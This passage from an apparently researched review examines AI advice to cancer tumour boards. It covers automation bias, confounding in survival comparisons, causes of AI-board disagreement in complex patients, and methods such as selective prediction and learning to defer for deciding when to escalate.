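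The clinicians agreed with each other slightly more after seeing the advice, but they still disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for a single clinician's choice rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. No clinicians reconsidered their choices without the AI, so some of the changes may have come from simply thinking again. The right dose was also unknown, and Niraula and colleagues judged the changes partly by the AI's own predictions of tumour control and side effects, which is circular if those predictions are wrong.

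ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* describes two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed with each other more with AI support. The fall in errors matters more, because people who copy the same advice will agree more even if the advice is wrong.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of the second look because some doctors work without the AI throughout. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients than doctors without it, but took longer and did not score higher than GPT-4 alone. In another, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. This is mildly encouraging for boards that decide before they see the advice, as the one in Mainz did,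 though diagnosis is a different task from choosing treatment.

### Right and wrong advice

A clinician can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, leads to the first mistake. Researchers need cases with a known answer to count both mistakes, so most experiments that do this concern diagnosis. None of the trials described here deliberately gave a tumour board both right and wrong treatment advice.

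Dermatologists mostly kept to their own opinions in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). The AI's advice therefore produced a net gain of 57 right answers. If the dermatologists had accepted every recommendation in these cases, the net gain would have been 815.

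Other clinicians accepted wrong advice much more often. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, they accepted it half the time, even though they reported trusting it less than correct advice.

The form of the advice also affects whether clinicians follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians read radiology cases with help from a language model. When the model gave a single wrong diagnosis in its standard format, they followed it in 25% to 31% of cases. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they chose the wrong top diagnosis in 63% to 80%. The list seems to have made the first option more persuasive, although it might have been expected to encourage doctors to consider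 alternatives. Systems for tumour boards often produce ranked lists of treatments, so developers should test whether these lists have the same effect.

These percentages can exaggerate the AI's influence, because doctors may make the same mistake without any advice. The cases that mislead an AI may also mislead doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points can be attributed to seeing the advice, and it was not statistically significant.

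Training does not remove the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% chose to do. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. Explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

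Warnings about specific recommendations may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone. However, the traffic light can only flag an error if the other models rate the advice poorly, and they may make the same error. In the South Korean pancreatic cohort, four different models all disagreed with the board on the same 17 cases.

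Treatment advice can also influence a decision without being followed exactly. A board might reject a three-drug combination that an AI recommends but settle on two drugs when it would otherwise have chosen one. A trial that counted only exact matches would miss this influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) looks for such shifts by placing treatment plans on a grid and comparing how often clinicians with and without AI choose the plan that the AI mentioned, a neighbouring plan or something else.

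### Survival when treatment matched the AI

Some researchers have used patient survival to judge whether the AI or the tumour board made the better recommendation. They ran the AI on old cases, so no patient was treated on its advice, and compared the survival of patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendation with that of patients whose treatment did not.

Two Chinese studies of Watson for Oncology found that patients whose treatment matched its recommendations survived longer. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, followed 235 patients with stomach cancer. Matched patients survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.374, meaning that matched patients died at little more than a third of the rate of the others. (The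 abstract gives the unadjusted figure, 0.312.) In a study of 175 patients with colorectal cancer, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020) report that unmatched patients died at 2.8 times the rate of matched ones.

The patients in the two groups differed before treatment began. Those differences could produce the same gap in results even if Watson's advice were no better than what the boards chose instead, a problem known as confounding.

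Suppose an AI recommends chemotherapy for 200 patients with the same stage of cancer, 100 fit and 100 frail. Doctors give it to 90 of the fit patients and 30 of the frail ones. Suppose also that the chemotherapy has no effect, so 90% of fit patients and 50% of frail patients survive for two years with or without it.

| | Fit | Frail | Survivors | Two-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the AI | 90 | 30 | 81 + 15 = 96 of 120 | 80% |
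| Treatment did not match | 10 | 70 | 9 + 35 = 44 of 80 | 55% |

Giving patients the treatment the AI recommends appears to raise survival by 25 percentage points, although the treatment had no effect. The gap arises because fit patients tend to get the standard treatment, which the AI also recommends.

In the stomach cancer study, the extent of the disease is a more likely confounder than fitness. The matched patients were slightly older and included more people with an ECOG score of 3, but their cancers were less advanced: 38% had the highest category of lymph node spread, compared with 52% of the others. These differences were not statistically significant. The analysis adjusted for overall stage, but stage has only four levels, and patients within one level can have very different prospects.

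The treatments that unmatched patients received are another reason to doubt that the mismatch itself shortened their lives. Of these 107 patients, 55 received SOX, a drug combination common in China that Watson could not recommend. Tian and colleagues consider SOX a reasonable alternative to a similar combination that Watson did offer. If they are right, over half of the unmatched patients had a treatment about as good as a matching one, so the mismatch is unlikely to have nearly halved average survival.

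Patients' finances can also confound the comparison. Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with later-stage disease gave up treatment or chose cheaper drugs because they could not afford the alternative. They also mention other illnesses, patients' preferences and a lack of social support as reasons for departing from Watson's advice. Treatment matched that advice for 88% of patients at stage I and 47% at stage IV, so the unmatched group contained more of the patients likely to die soonest.

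#### Opposite results in early and advanced liver cancer

In a much larger study of liver cancer, treatment that matched the AI's recommendation was associated with longer survival in early disease and shorter survival in advanced disease. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, used a South Korean registry of 13,614 patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's recorded details and the guidelines from the time of diagnosis. The models' recommendations matched the treatment received for only 27% to 33% of patients.

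Across all stages, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation died at a slightly lower rate (hazard ratio 0.946). That average concealed opposite results at the two ends of the scale:

| Hazard ratio for death, matched against unmatched (ChatGPT 4o) | Early stage | Advanced stage |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.626 | 2.271 |
| Adjusted for recorded characteristics | 0.743 | 1.650 |
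| Groups weighted to make them similar | 0.847 | 1.513 |

Differences in liver function probably explain much of this. In early disease, the models often recommended surgery, while doctors chose gentler treatments for many patients with poor liver function. Patients whose treatment matched the models' advice therefore had healthier livers, with more platelets and higher levels of albumin, a protein the liver makes.

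In advanced disease, the models usually recommended drugs or supportive care. When a patient's liver still worked well, doctors often chose another treatment, such as injecting chemotherapy into the tumour's blood supply and then blocking that supply. This time the unmatched patients had healthier livers, and 24% of them had cancer outside the liver, compared with 62% of the matched patients. The matched group also included people for whom the model recommended supportive care and the doctors chose it, many of whom would have died soon under any plan.

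Both hazard ratios move closer to 1, which would mean no difference, when the researchers account for more of the differences between patients, but neither reaches 1. The remaining difference could be a real effect of treatment or the result of something the registry did not record, such as where the tumour was and whether a surgeon could safely remove it. Yang and colleagues present the results as associations, not as proof that either side chose better. Healthier livers may make the AI's advice look good in early disease and the doctors' departures from it look good in advanced disease.

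Comparing patients who had the same treatment tests a model's advice more directly. If a model could identify the patients most likely to benefit from destroying a tumour with heat, then among everyone who had that procedure, those for whom the model had recommended it should have lived longer. In early liver cancer, however, their median survival was similar to or lower than that of all patients who had the procedure.

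## Why agreement falls in complex patients

An AI system might agree less often with a tumour board about complex patients for five main reasons. The AI may lack facts the board has. It may reason poorly where guidelines conflict or don't cover the case. Boards may disagree with each other about such patients. The AI and the board may weigh benefit and harm differently. Finally, the scoring may be harsher on complex cases, so equally good advice gets a lower percentage. Several of these can be true at once, and each can produce the same disagreement.

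In an invented example, a frail woman of 82 has just had surgery for stage III colon cancer, meaning it had spread to nearby lymph nodes. According to the review *Colorectal Cancer*, the standard chemotherapy after surgery combines capecitabine or a similar drug with oxaliplatin, and adding oxaliplatin improves survival. The board recommends capecitabine alone, the AI recommends both drugs, and a researcher records a disagreement.

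### Facts missing from the case summary

An AI may disagree with a tumour board because the board knows things about the patient that the case summary leaves out. A woman's summary may give her age, the stage of her cancer and an ECOG score of 1, and nothing else about her health. But a nurse on the board has seen that she cannot get out of a chair without help, and her surgeon knows that she would accept tablets but not the infusions that oxaliplatin requires. A researcher could test this explanation by adding both facts to the summary and asking the AI again.

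If agreement falls in complex patients because the case summary leaves out facts, adding those facts should restore it. A doctor who reads only the summary should also have about as much trouble as the AI in matching the board's recommendations.

Some facts about a patient are never written down. Gehrisch and colleagues used the referral to the board to fill in a standard form for each of their 45 pancreatic cancer patients. None of the referrals recorded which treatment the patient wanted, and only one mentioned weight loss. Other facts are in the patient's file but not in the referral. For example, one referral did not mention that the patient had already had three unsuccessful biopsies. GPT-4 recommended another biopsy, while the board chose chemotherapy.

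A summary can also be out of date or wrong. Another patient's referral gave a high level of CA 19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, but the level had returned to normal after doctors drained a blocked bile duct. A third referral listed the cancer as having spread, but the scan showed only an unclear spot on the lung. GPT-4 recommended palliative treatment for that patient, but the board wanted keyhole surgery to identify the spot.

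Social circumstances are often missing too. Jo and colleagues recorded whether each patient had a relative who could help with care, but they do not list this among the details given to the models. Konzmann and colleagues describe a study in which disagreements often arose from frailty or limited local resources that the researchers had not included in the instructions.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reports that agreement rose from 66.7% (20 patients) to 93.3% (28 patients) when the researchers told the AI whether the tumours were potentially removable. The patients and the board's decisions had not changed, so the added fact probably explains most of the rise. But whether surgeons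 can remove the tumours largely determines the treatment, and judging that is a large part of the board's work. Adding a less decisive fact, such as the patient's frailty, might have a much smaller effect.

Gehrisch and colleagues found no significant difference in the amount of missing data between patients for whom GPT-4 and the board agreed and those for whom they disagreed. This is weak evidence against the idea that incomplete or inaccurate data explains the disagreement. Their comparison checked only whether each item was present, so it could not detect an outdated blood result or a wrong stage. It also could not test the effect of patients' preferences, which were missing for everyone.

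The Siena brain tumour study is a stronger objection, because a specialist who read only the short summaries given to GPT-4 matched the board significantly more often than the model did.

### Reasoning where guidelines conflict or end

The 82-year-old's summary might instead describe her difficulty standing and her wish to avoid infusions, and the AI might still recommend oxaliplatin because that is the usual treatment for stage III. The AI would then have had the relevant facts but not used them properly. To check this, a researcher could give the same summary to several independent oncologists. If nearly all of them left out oxaliplatin, missing information would not explain the AI's recommendation. The researcher could also delete the signs of frailty from the summary and see whether the AI's answer changed.

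If this explanation is right, the AI will make mistakes even when the text contains all the relevant information, and better guidance should help even without new facts about the patient.

Two of the disagreements in the study by Gehrisch and colleagues fit this description. In one, according to the CT report, the images were too poor to show whether the tumour was removable. The board asked for another scan, but GPT-4 recommended surgery. In the other, the tumour was borderline removable, which doctors usually treat with chemotherapy before surgery. GPT-4 recommended chemotherapy first, but the board chose immediate surgery because the patient was malnourished and had a narrowing of the digestive tract that doctors could not treat with an endoscope. The researchers judged the causes afterwards and found no evident cause for five of the 12 disagreements.

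Benchmarks also show failures of this kind, most often when a patient's case had to move to another section of the same guideline. In HemaGuide's small ablation study, adding similar past cases, published research and a fuller statement of the question helped with advanced cases that the system could not solve using the guideline flowcharts alone. These additions gave no new facts about the patient, though some of the gain may have come from copying the local board's habits.

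For frail patients, the most useful comparison is between MedGemma and Gemini in the Ankara study, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, in which only Gemini had the guideline. Going by the published percentages, MedGemma at its lower temperature setting fully agreed with the board for 148 of 244 patients with an ECOG score of 0 or 1 (61%) and for 23 of 56 with a higher score (41%). Gemini's agreement did not fall significantly.

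Gemini may still have done worse with less fit patients, though by a smaller margin than MedGemma. Raters judged Gemini's advice safe for 86% of the fitter patients and 75% of the less fit ones, a difference that chance could explain. They judged MedGemma's advice safe for 66% and 45%. Both models received the same facts, so if the gap between the models is real, MedGemma's weaker results with less fit patients came partly from the model itself or from its lack of a guideline.

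### Boards that disagree with each other

Boards might also disagree with each other about the woman's treatment, even if the summary is complete and the AI's reasoning is sound. If ten boards reviewed her case, four might recommend capecitabine alone, three the combination and three no chemotherapy. An AI that recommended the combination would disagree with seven of them, and even one that chose the most common recommendation, capecitabine alone, would disagree with six. To find out whether boards differ, a researcher would have to send her case to several of them.

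If this explanation is right, the AI's agreement with boards should fall in the cases where boards agree less with each other. The sarcoma ring trial and the Japanese study of molecular boards are good evidence that boards disagree when they have little trial evidence. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which expert teams differed over whether pancreatic tumours were removable and how to treat them.

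In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the board and the model each departed from the German guideline for nine of the 30 patients. If their departures were unrelated, they would be expected to overlap in about 2.7 patients, but they overlapped in five. An overlap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In the study's classification by cause, six of the 14 major deviations in the model's 90 individual answers came from situations where the guideline left open the choice between chemotherapy and surveillance. The same patients may well be difficult for both the model and the board, although 30 patients are too few to be sure.

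None of this shows that boards disagree more about frail patients. Everyone in the sarcoma trial was fit, and no published study appears to have sent the same frail patients to several boards. *A population-based cohort study on adherence to practice guidelines for adjuvant chemotherapy* provides some indirect evidence from Sweden. Doctors mostly followed the guideline on chemotherapy for stage III colon cancer in younger and healthier patients, but much less often in some other groups. Patients discussed by a board after surgery were more likely to have chemotherapy planned, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and lymph node stage. Treatment for someone like the 82-year-old may therefore depend partly on who considers her case. But boards discussed older and sicker patients less often, and the adjustment may not have captured every difference between patients who were discussed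 and those who were not.

### Different weighing of benefit and harm

The AI and the board could recommend different treatments for the woman even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose both estimate that adding oxaliplatin would lower her risk of recurrence by three percentage points and raise her risk of a hospital stay by 15 (these figures are invented), but the AI's recommendation gives more weight to preventing recurrence and the board's gives more to keeping her out of hospital. To detect this, a researcher would collect estimates as well as recommendations from both. If the AI's estimate of the added risk of a hospital stay were only two points, the problem would be its knowledge or reasoning, not the weight it gave to each outcome.

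If the AI weighs considerations differently from the board, it should regularly recommend more treatment than the board, or regularly less. Several studies have found such a one-sided pattern, including Birsin and colleagues' study of stage II colon cancer and the Siena study, where the models leaned towards more treatment than the board.

*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* reports that models from every family it tested tended to recommend more aggressive treatment than the board. But one of its examples reflects a factual error. The board thought lymphoma unlikely in a patient without symptoms and advised follow-up scans. The model Gemma described the same patient as having lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the brain. Aggressive treatment might be reasonable for that disease, so the example does not show that the model weighed benefit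 and harm differently from the board.

The direction of disagreement also depends on the model. In Ankara, MedGemma at its lower temperature recommended chemotherapy for 49 patients for whom the board had chosen surveillance, and surveillance for only one patient for whom the board had chosen chemotherapy. Gemini disagreed in each direction for eight patients. The patients and the board were the same, so the patients' complexity cannot by itself explain MedGemma's bias towards chemotherapy. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, the more cautious of the two models agreed less with the board. GPT-4 also tended to recommend less treatment than the board for older Swiss patients.

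Even a consistent bias towards treatment does not prove that the AI weighs outcomes differently from the board. The facts missing from a frail patient's summary are mostly reasons to treat less, such as falls, weight loss or a refusal of infusions. An AI that isn't given these facts will recommend more treatment than the board, even if it would weigh them the same way. To show that the weighing differs, researchers would need to find the bias in frail patients whose summaries were complete, and none of these studies did.

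### Falls created by the score

A researcher who asks only whether the woman should have chemotherapy would count the AI and the board as agreeing, but one who also compares the drugs would count them as disagreeing. Birsin and colleagues scored the same answers under both rules and found much higher agreement under the simpler one.

The way agreement is scored changes the overall percentage. It creates a fall in complex patients only if it is harsher on them, which can happen when their plans have more parts. Suppose an AI matches the board on each part of a plan 90% of the time, and the parts are independent. It will match a two-part plan in full 81% of the time (0.9²) and a five-part plan 59% of the time (0.9⁵), although its advice on each part is equally good. In practice, an AI that matches the board on one part is more likely to match it on the others, so the fall would usually be smaller.

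In the Munich study of gastrointestinal cancers, stricter scoring lowered agreement mainly for patients who needed chemotherapy.

A scoring rule can also count two plans with the same goal as disagreeing. Jo and colleagues classified every plan by its first treatment, so immediate surgery disagreed with chemotherapy followed by surgery, even though both plans aimed to remove the tumour. This kind of disagreement is much less likely when a tumour cannot be removed, which may partly explain why at least one of the four models agreed with the board in each of the 31 cases with unremovable tumours.

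In HemaGuide's Munich test, about 57% of the disagreements were over alternative drug combinations that the guidelines allowed. Counting those as agreement would raise the agreement rate from 81.8% to about 92%. Relapsed patients may have more such alternatives, in which case strict scoring would lower their agreement most, but Zoller and colleagues do not report how many of these disagreements involved relapsed patients.

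Small groups can also make agreement appear to rise or fall by chance, although they do not lower it on average. If the true rate is 80%, agreement in a group of 11 patients will be 91% or higher about a third of the time and 64% or lower about a sixth of the time.

The way agreement is scored does not explain every fall in agreement. For many older Swiss patients, GPT-4 and the board disagreed about whether to aim for a cure, which is a serious difference under any reasonable scoring rule.

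### What each kind of evidence can separate

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with one board, on past or live cases | Whether agreement falls, and for which patients | Which of the five explanations is right |
| A doctor reads the same summary as the AI | Whether the summary contained enough information | Whether the AI reasoned poorly or weighed outcomes differently |
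| One fact added or changed | Whether that fact changes the AI's advice | The effect of other missing facts |
| Several boards judge the same case | How much boards disagree | Why they disagree |
| Counts of over- and undertreatment | Whether disagreements are one-sided | Whether missing facts or different weighing caused this |
| The same answers scored under two rules | How much depends on the scoring | Whether the differences matter to patients |
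| Benchmark with a fixed answer key | How well the AI handles a written case | Whether other answers are also acceptable |

The high agreement in the hardest Siena cases appears to contradict two of the explanations, that AI reasons poorly in cases that guidelines don't cover and that boards disagree most in those cases. Tini and colleagues suggest that doctors and the model both default to aggressive treatment when options are limited, but the board recommended radiotherapy for fewer than half of these patients. With only 11 patients in the analysis, chance alone could explain the high agreement.

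HemaGuide's agreement with tumour boards was about the same in Munich as in the silent trial in Heidelberg. This does not show that agreement is as high in the most complex patients, because the results are not broken down by frailty or earlier treatment and both tests excluded cases with too little diagnostic information.

Results for advanced bowel cancer also conflict. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 1,423 cases in which three models agreed with the board 62.5% to 65.4% of the time, and metastatic disease was associated with lower agreement for the best of them. That analysis left out cases in which the model's answers varied. Such cases were more common in metastatic disease, so the analysis may understate the fall. A study of 30 selected patients with metastatic, recurrent or multiple bowel cancers found 86.7% agreement, but it compared only the broad treatment strategy,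 which may explain much of the difference.

The number of realistic treatments may affect agreement more than the cancer's stage does. When bowel cancer has spread to the liver, surgery may still be possible, before or after chemotherapy, so the AI and the board can disagree in more ways than they can over metastatic pancreatic cancer.

### What is established for each kind of complexity

Tumour boards are known to disagree with each other where evidence is thin, which limits how often any AI can agree with a board on such cases, however good its advice. Poor reasoning may lower agreement further, since agreement was well below this limit for three of the four models tested on the sarcoma cases, but that test had only five cases.

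The effect of rarity on its own is unknown. Sarcomas are rare and also lack good trials, and the lack of trials may entirely explain the boards' disagreement. Studying a rare cancer with a clear guideline would better test the effect of rarity.

Missing facts are an established cause of disagreement. The liver experiment shows that adding one decisive fact can restore agreement, and the faulty referrals in Hamburg show that the problem occurs in practice. How much of the overall fall missing facts explain is unclear, partly because many studies exclude patients with incomplete records.

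None of the five explanations is established for patients who have had many treatments. Models usually change their advice when told that a treatment has failed, so ignoring the failure is unlikely to be the main problem. HemaGuide's ablation suggests that access to similar past cases and published research can help, but the evidence comes from only five patients.

The way a study scores agreement changes how much it reports, and the Munich results show that scoring can widen the gap between groups of patients. Nobody has shown that it does so between frail and fit patients. Some models tend to recommend more or less treatment than the board does, but the studies do not show that this tendency causes the fall in agreement for any particular kind of complex patient.

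The role of frailty is the least settled. Agreement fell in older or less fit patients in several studies, plausibly because case summaries rarely describe frailty. The Ankara results suggest that the choice of model, or access to a guideline, also matters. Frailty may not have caused the fall in the Swiss patients. Age and ASA score, a measure of general health, were closely related, and Nikitaras and colleagues report that only age remained associated with disagreement when the analysis included both. GPT-4 had the patients' ages and ASA scores but no measure of frailty, so it may have relied too heavily on age, while the board could also consider how fit each patient was.

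## When to defer, override or escalate

When a tumour board and an AI system disagree, the board's members seldom know why but must still make a recommendation. How much the disagreement should worry them depends on how often each is right about similar patients.

Suppose every patient has exactly one acceptable treatment, and the board and the AI make errors independently and never make the same error. The board is right in 95% of routine cases and the AI in 90%. In complex cases, such as those of frail patients, the board is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%. All these figures are invented.

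| | Routine cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85.5% | 42% |
| Only the board right | 9.5% | 28% |
| Only the AI right | 4.5% | 18% |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 0.5% | 12% |
| **They disagree** | **14.5%** | **58%** |
| Of the disagreements: board right | 66% | 48% |
| Of the disagreements: AI right | 31% | 31% |
| Of the disagreements: neither right | 3% | 21% |

The AI is right in 31% of disagreements in both columns. A board that is less sure of its plan for a frail patient therefore has no more reason to adopt the AI's plan than it would in a routine case. The board and the AI are both wrong in a larger share of disagreements about frail patients.

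Overriding the AI is a better immediate choice than deferring to it in both routine and complex disputes, but the board's plan is right in only 48% of the complex ones, compared with 66% of the routine ones. This favours escalating complex disputes, because a review can be right less often and still improve on the board's plan. Reviewers should also be free to propose a third plan, because neither the AI's plan nor the board's is right in 21% of complex disputes.

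Routine disagreements are worth checking too. If a second board, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, decided every disputed case, it would get 95% of the routine ones and 70% of the complex ones right, gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. Reviewing a routine case also usually takes less work, since somebody may only have to look up the guideline or confirm the stage. Few hospitals could send every disputed complex case to a second board, because 58 of every 100 complex cases are disputed.

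### Several good options and unequal harms

Many patients have more than one acceptable treatment. Suppose each frail patient has two equally good treatments, and the board and the AI, when they choose well, are equally likely to pick either. They would then disagree in 79% of complex cases instead of 58%, although neither had become less accurate. Both plans would be good in 27% of those disagreements. A review can't improve on either plan in those cases, but the patient may well prefer one. Where boards themselves differ as widely as they did in the sarcoma ring trial, a disagreement with an AI is weak evidence that anyone has made a mistake.

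Wrongly ignoring the AI may also do more or less harm than wrongly following it. Suppose the AI warns that the board's drug could damage a patient's failing kidneys and recommends a milder one. Wrongly ignoring the warning would do 10 units of harm, while wrongly following it would do 1, because the milder drug works slightly less well. Leaving aside cases in which both the AI and the board are wrong, the expected harm at the odds for complex cases is 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 if the board keeps its plan and 0.48 × 1 = 0.48 if it switches. Switching is therefore safer here, even though the board is more likely to be right.

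The AI's plan is the safer choice when wrongly ignoring it would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly following it (0.48 / 0.31). The calculation should also include the harm from delay. If a tumour is growing quickly, waiting three weeks for another opinion could do more harm than either plan.

### Why agreement can mislead

The example assumed that the board and the AI never make the same error, so they were right whenever they agreed. In practice they may make the same error, for instance because both relied on the same faulty referral. Suppose that in 100 complex cases both are right in 55, only the board is right in 15, only the AI is right in 5, and both choose the same wrong treatment in the other 25. The board is still right in 70 cases and the AI in 60, but they now agree in 80 cases instead of 42. In 25 of those 80 (31%), the patient gets a wrong treatment that the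 agreement seemed to confirm.

Something like this nearly happened to the man with prostate cancer whose board at first overlooked his earlier radiotherapy. If the documents had not mentioned it, an AI that read them could easily have proposed more radiotherapy too. Their agreement would have shown only that both reasoned the same way from incomplete facts.

Asking several AI models does not remove the problem, because they can fail on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that hospitals need systems that detect when a case is beyond a model's competence and pass the decision to a clinician.

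### Selective prediction

One way for an AI system to defer is selective prediction, in which the system gives each answer an uncertainty score and withholds the answer if the score is too high. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. The aim is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the risk below a chosen limit. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 and distinguishes two versions. Developers can leave the model unchanged and set a threshold afterwards, or they can train the model to abstain. The paper finds that models trained to abstain appear better mainly because they give better answers, not because they select more accurately which answers to withhold.

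*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold. Developers test the system on cases with known answers and, for each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the answers it would let through. They then estimate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and choose the most permissive threshold that keeps this estimate within the limit.

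The number of test cases therefore matters. Suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of up to 5%. If 4 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 2% and the upper 95% confidence bound is about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. If 2 of 100 are wrong, the observed rate is still 2%, but the bound is about 6%, so the threshold fails. Most of the tumour board studies had fewer than 200 cases in total, and far fewer of any one kind.

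A limit on the overall error rate may not protect frail patients. If a system has a 3% error rate in 950 fit patients and a 30% error rate in 50 frail ones, its overall error rate is 4.4%, which may still be within the limit. The hospital would need a separate threshold for frail patients, and enough frail cases with known answers to set it. Any guarantee about the error rate also assumes that future patients resemble the test cases, which may stop being true when a new drug arrives.

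Language models don't abstain reliably on their own. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested them on multiple-choice medical questions and found that even highly accurate models often answered when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or more elaborate instructions. A tumour board can easily apply this by listing "not enough information to recommend a treatment" among the permitted answers in the model's instructions.

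When an AI system abstains, the clinician still has to work out what to do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) criticises earlier research on abstention for treating every withheld answer alike. If a mutation test is missing, the system should ask for it. If the record is complete but trials give no clear answer, another test won't help, and the case needs people with more experience.

### Learning to defer

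In a related method called learning to defer, the AI hands the case to a human, so "defer" means nearly the opposite of what it has meant so far. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with framing this in 2018 as a way to make the human and the AI more accurate together. Unlike selective prediction, which uses only the AI's uncertainty, learning to defer also considers how well the human is likely to do on the same case.

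The aim is to minimise the errors of the human and the AI combined, plus the cost of the human's time. For each case, the system compares two quantities:

- the chance that the AI is wrong
- the chance that the human is wrong, plus the cost of asking

The system passes a case to the board if the board's expected error, plus an allowance for its time, is smaller than the AI's expected error. In the invented example, the AI is wrong in 10% of routine cases and the board in 5%, so the AI should keep a routine case only if the board's time is worth more than five percentage points of accuracy. For complex cases, the threshold is ten points. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews systems that choose the most suitable of several experts. A hospital could use one to choose between its own board and a specialist centre.

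The method is hard to apply to tumour boards because developers need to know how often the board is wrong, and most studies treat the board's decision as the correct answer. A system trained on that assumption would refer every case to the board in which the AI had any chance of being wrong, unless training also penalised it for using the board's time. Developers would need an independent standard, such as a panel that judges the AI's and the board's recommendations without knowing their source.

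### CancerGUIDE

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's inconsistency can predict its errors. Thirteen oncologists traced 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer through an American guideline and recorded the treatment it led to, taking an average of 46.5 minutes per patient. The researchers then gave the same patients' notes to several models, more than once each. The best model matched the oncologists' treatment in 36% of cases. That is low, but the guideline led to 48 different treatments in this group, and when two oncologists assessed the same 11 patients, their treatments matched in only about 64% of cases.

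Models that gave the same answer each time were more often right. The researchers used this consistency, along with agreement between different models, to train a simple classifier that predicts whether a recommendation is correct. Agreement between models was the strongest signal. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.804, meaning it would rate a correct recommendation above an incorrect one about 80% of the time.

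The average slightly overstates how well the method works. The classifier did best on Llama 3.3, whose errors were easy to predict because it was right in only 11% of cases. For DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.582, little better than chance, when the classifier could not use other models' answers.

Checking the models' answers for inconsistency, without any answers from oncologists, revealed about 40% of their errors. If that rate applied to the best model, the check would catch 31 of its 77 errors and miss 46. Even if it flagged no correct recommendations, about half of the 90 left unflagged would be wrong. It therefore makes sense to escalate when a model's answers are inconsistent, but consistent answers are a poor reason to defer to it. The check can't reveal an error that a model makes every time, as Llama 3.2 may have done in one of the sarcoma cases.

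### Four policies

If a hospital had 80 routine and 20 complex patients, and accuracy was the same as in the first example, the board would make 4 errors in the routine cases and 6 in the complex ones.

**The board always decides, without AI.** The board can question the surgeon, look at the scans and find out what the patient wants, and in the example it is more accurate than the AI. Responsibility is clear, and automation bias cannot affect the decision. Nobody has shown that AI advice to a tumour board improves patients' outcomes, so the burden of proof is on those who want to add it. However, nothing outside the board catches the 10 errors it makes in the example.

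**The AI handles routine cases.** Boards are short of time, and many routine patients need only the treatment that the guideline specifies. Taking these cases off the agenda would give the board more time for patients who need discussion, as NHS England's framework already aims to do with agreed standards of care. In the example, however, the AI would make 8 errors in routine cases instead of the board's 4. To offset the 4 extra errors, the added time would have to raise the board's accuracy in complex cases from 70% to 90%. If the AI were right in 94% of routine cases, an increase to 74% would be enough.

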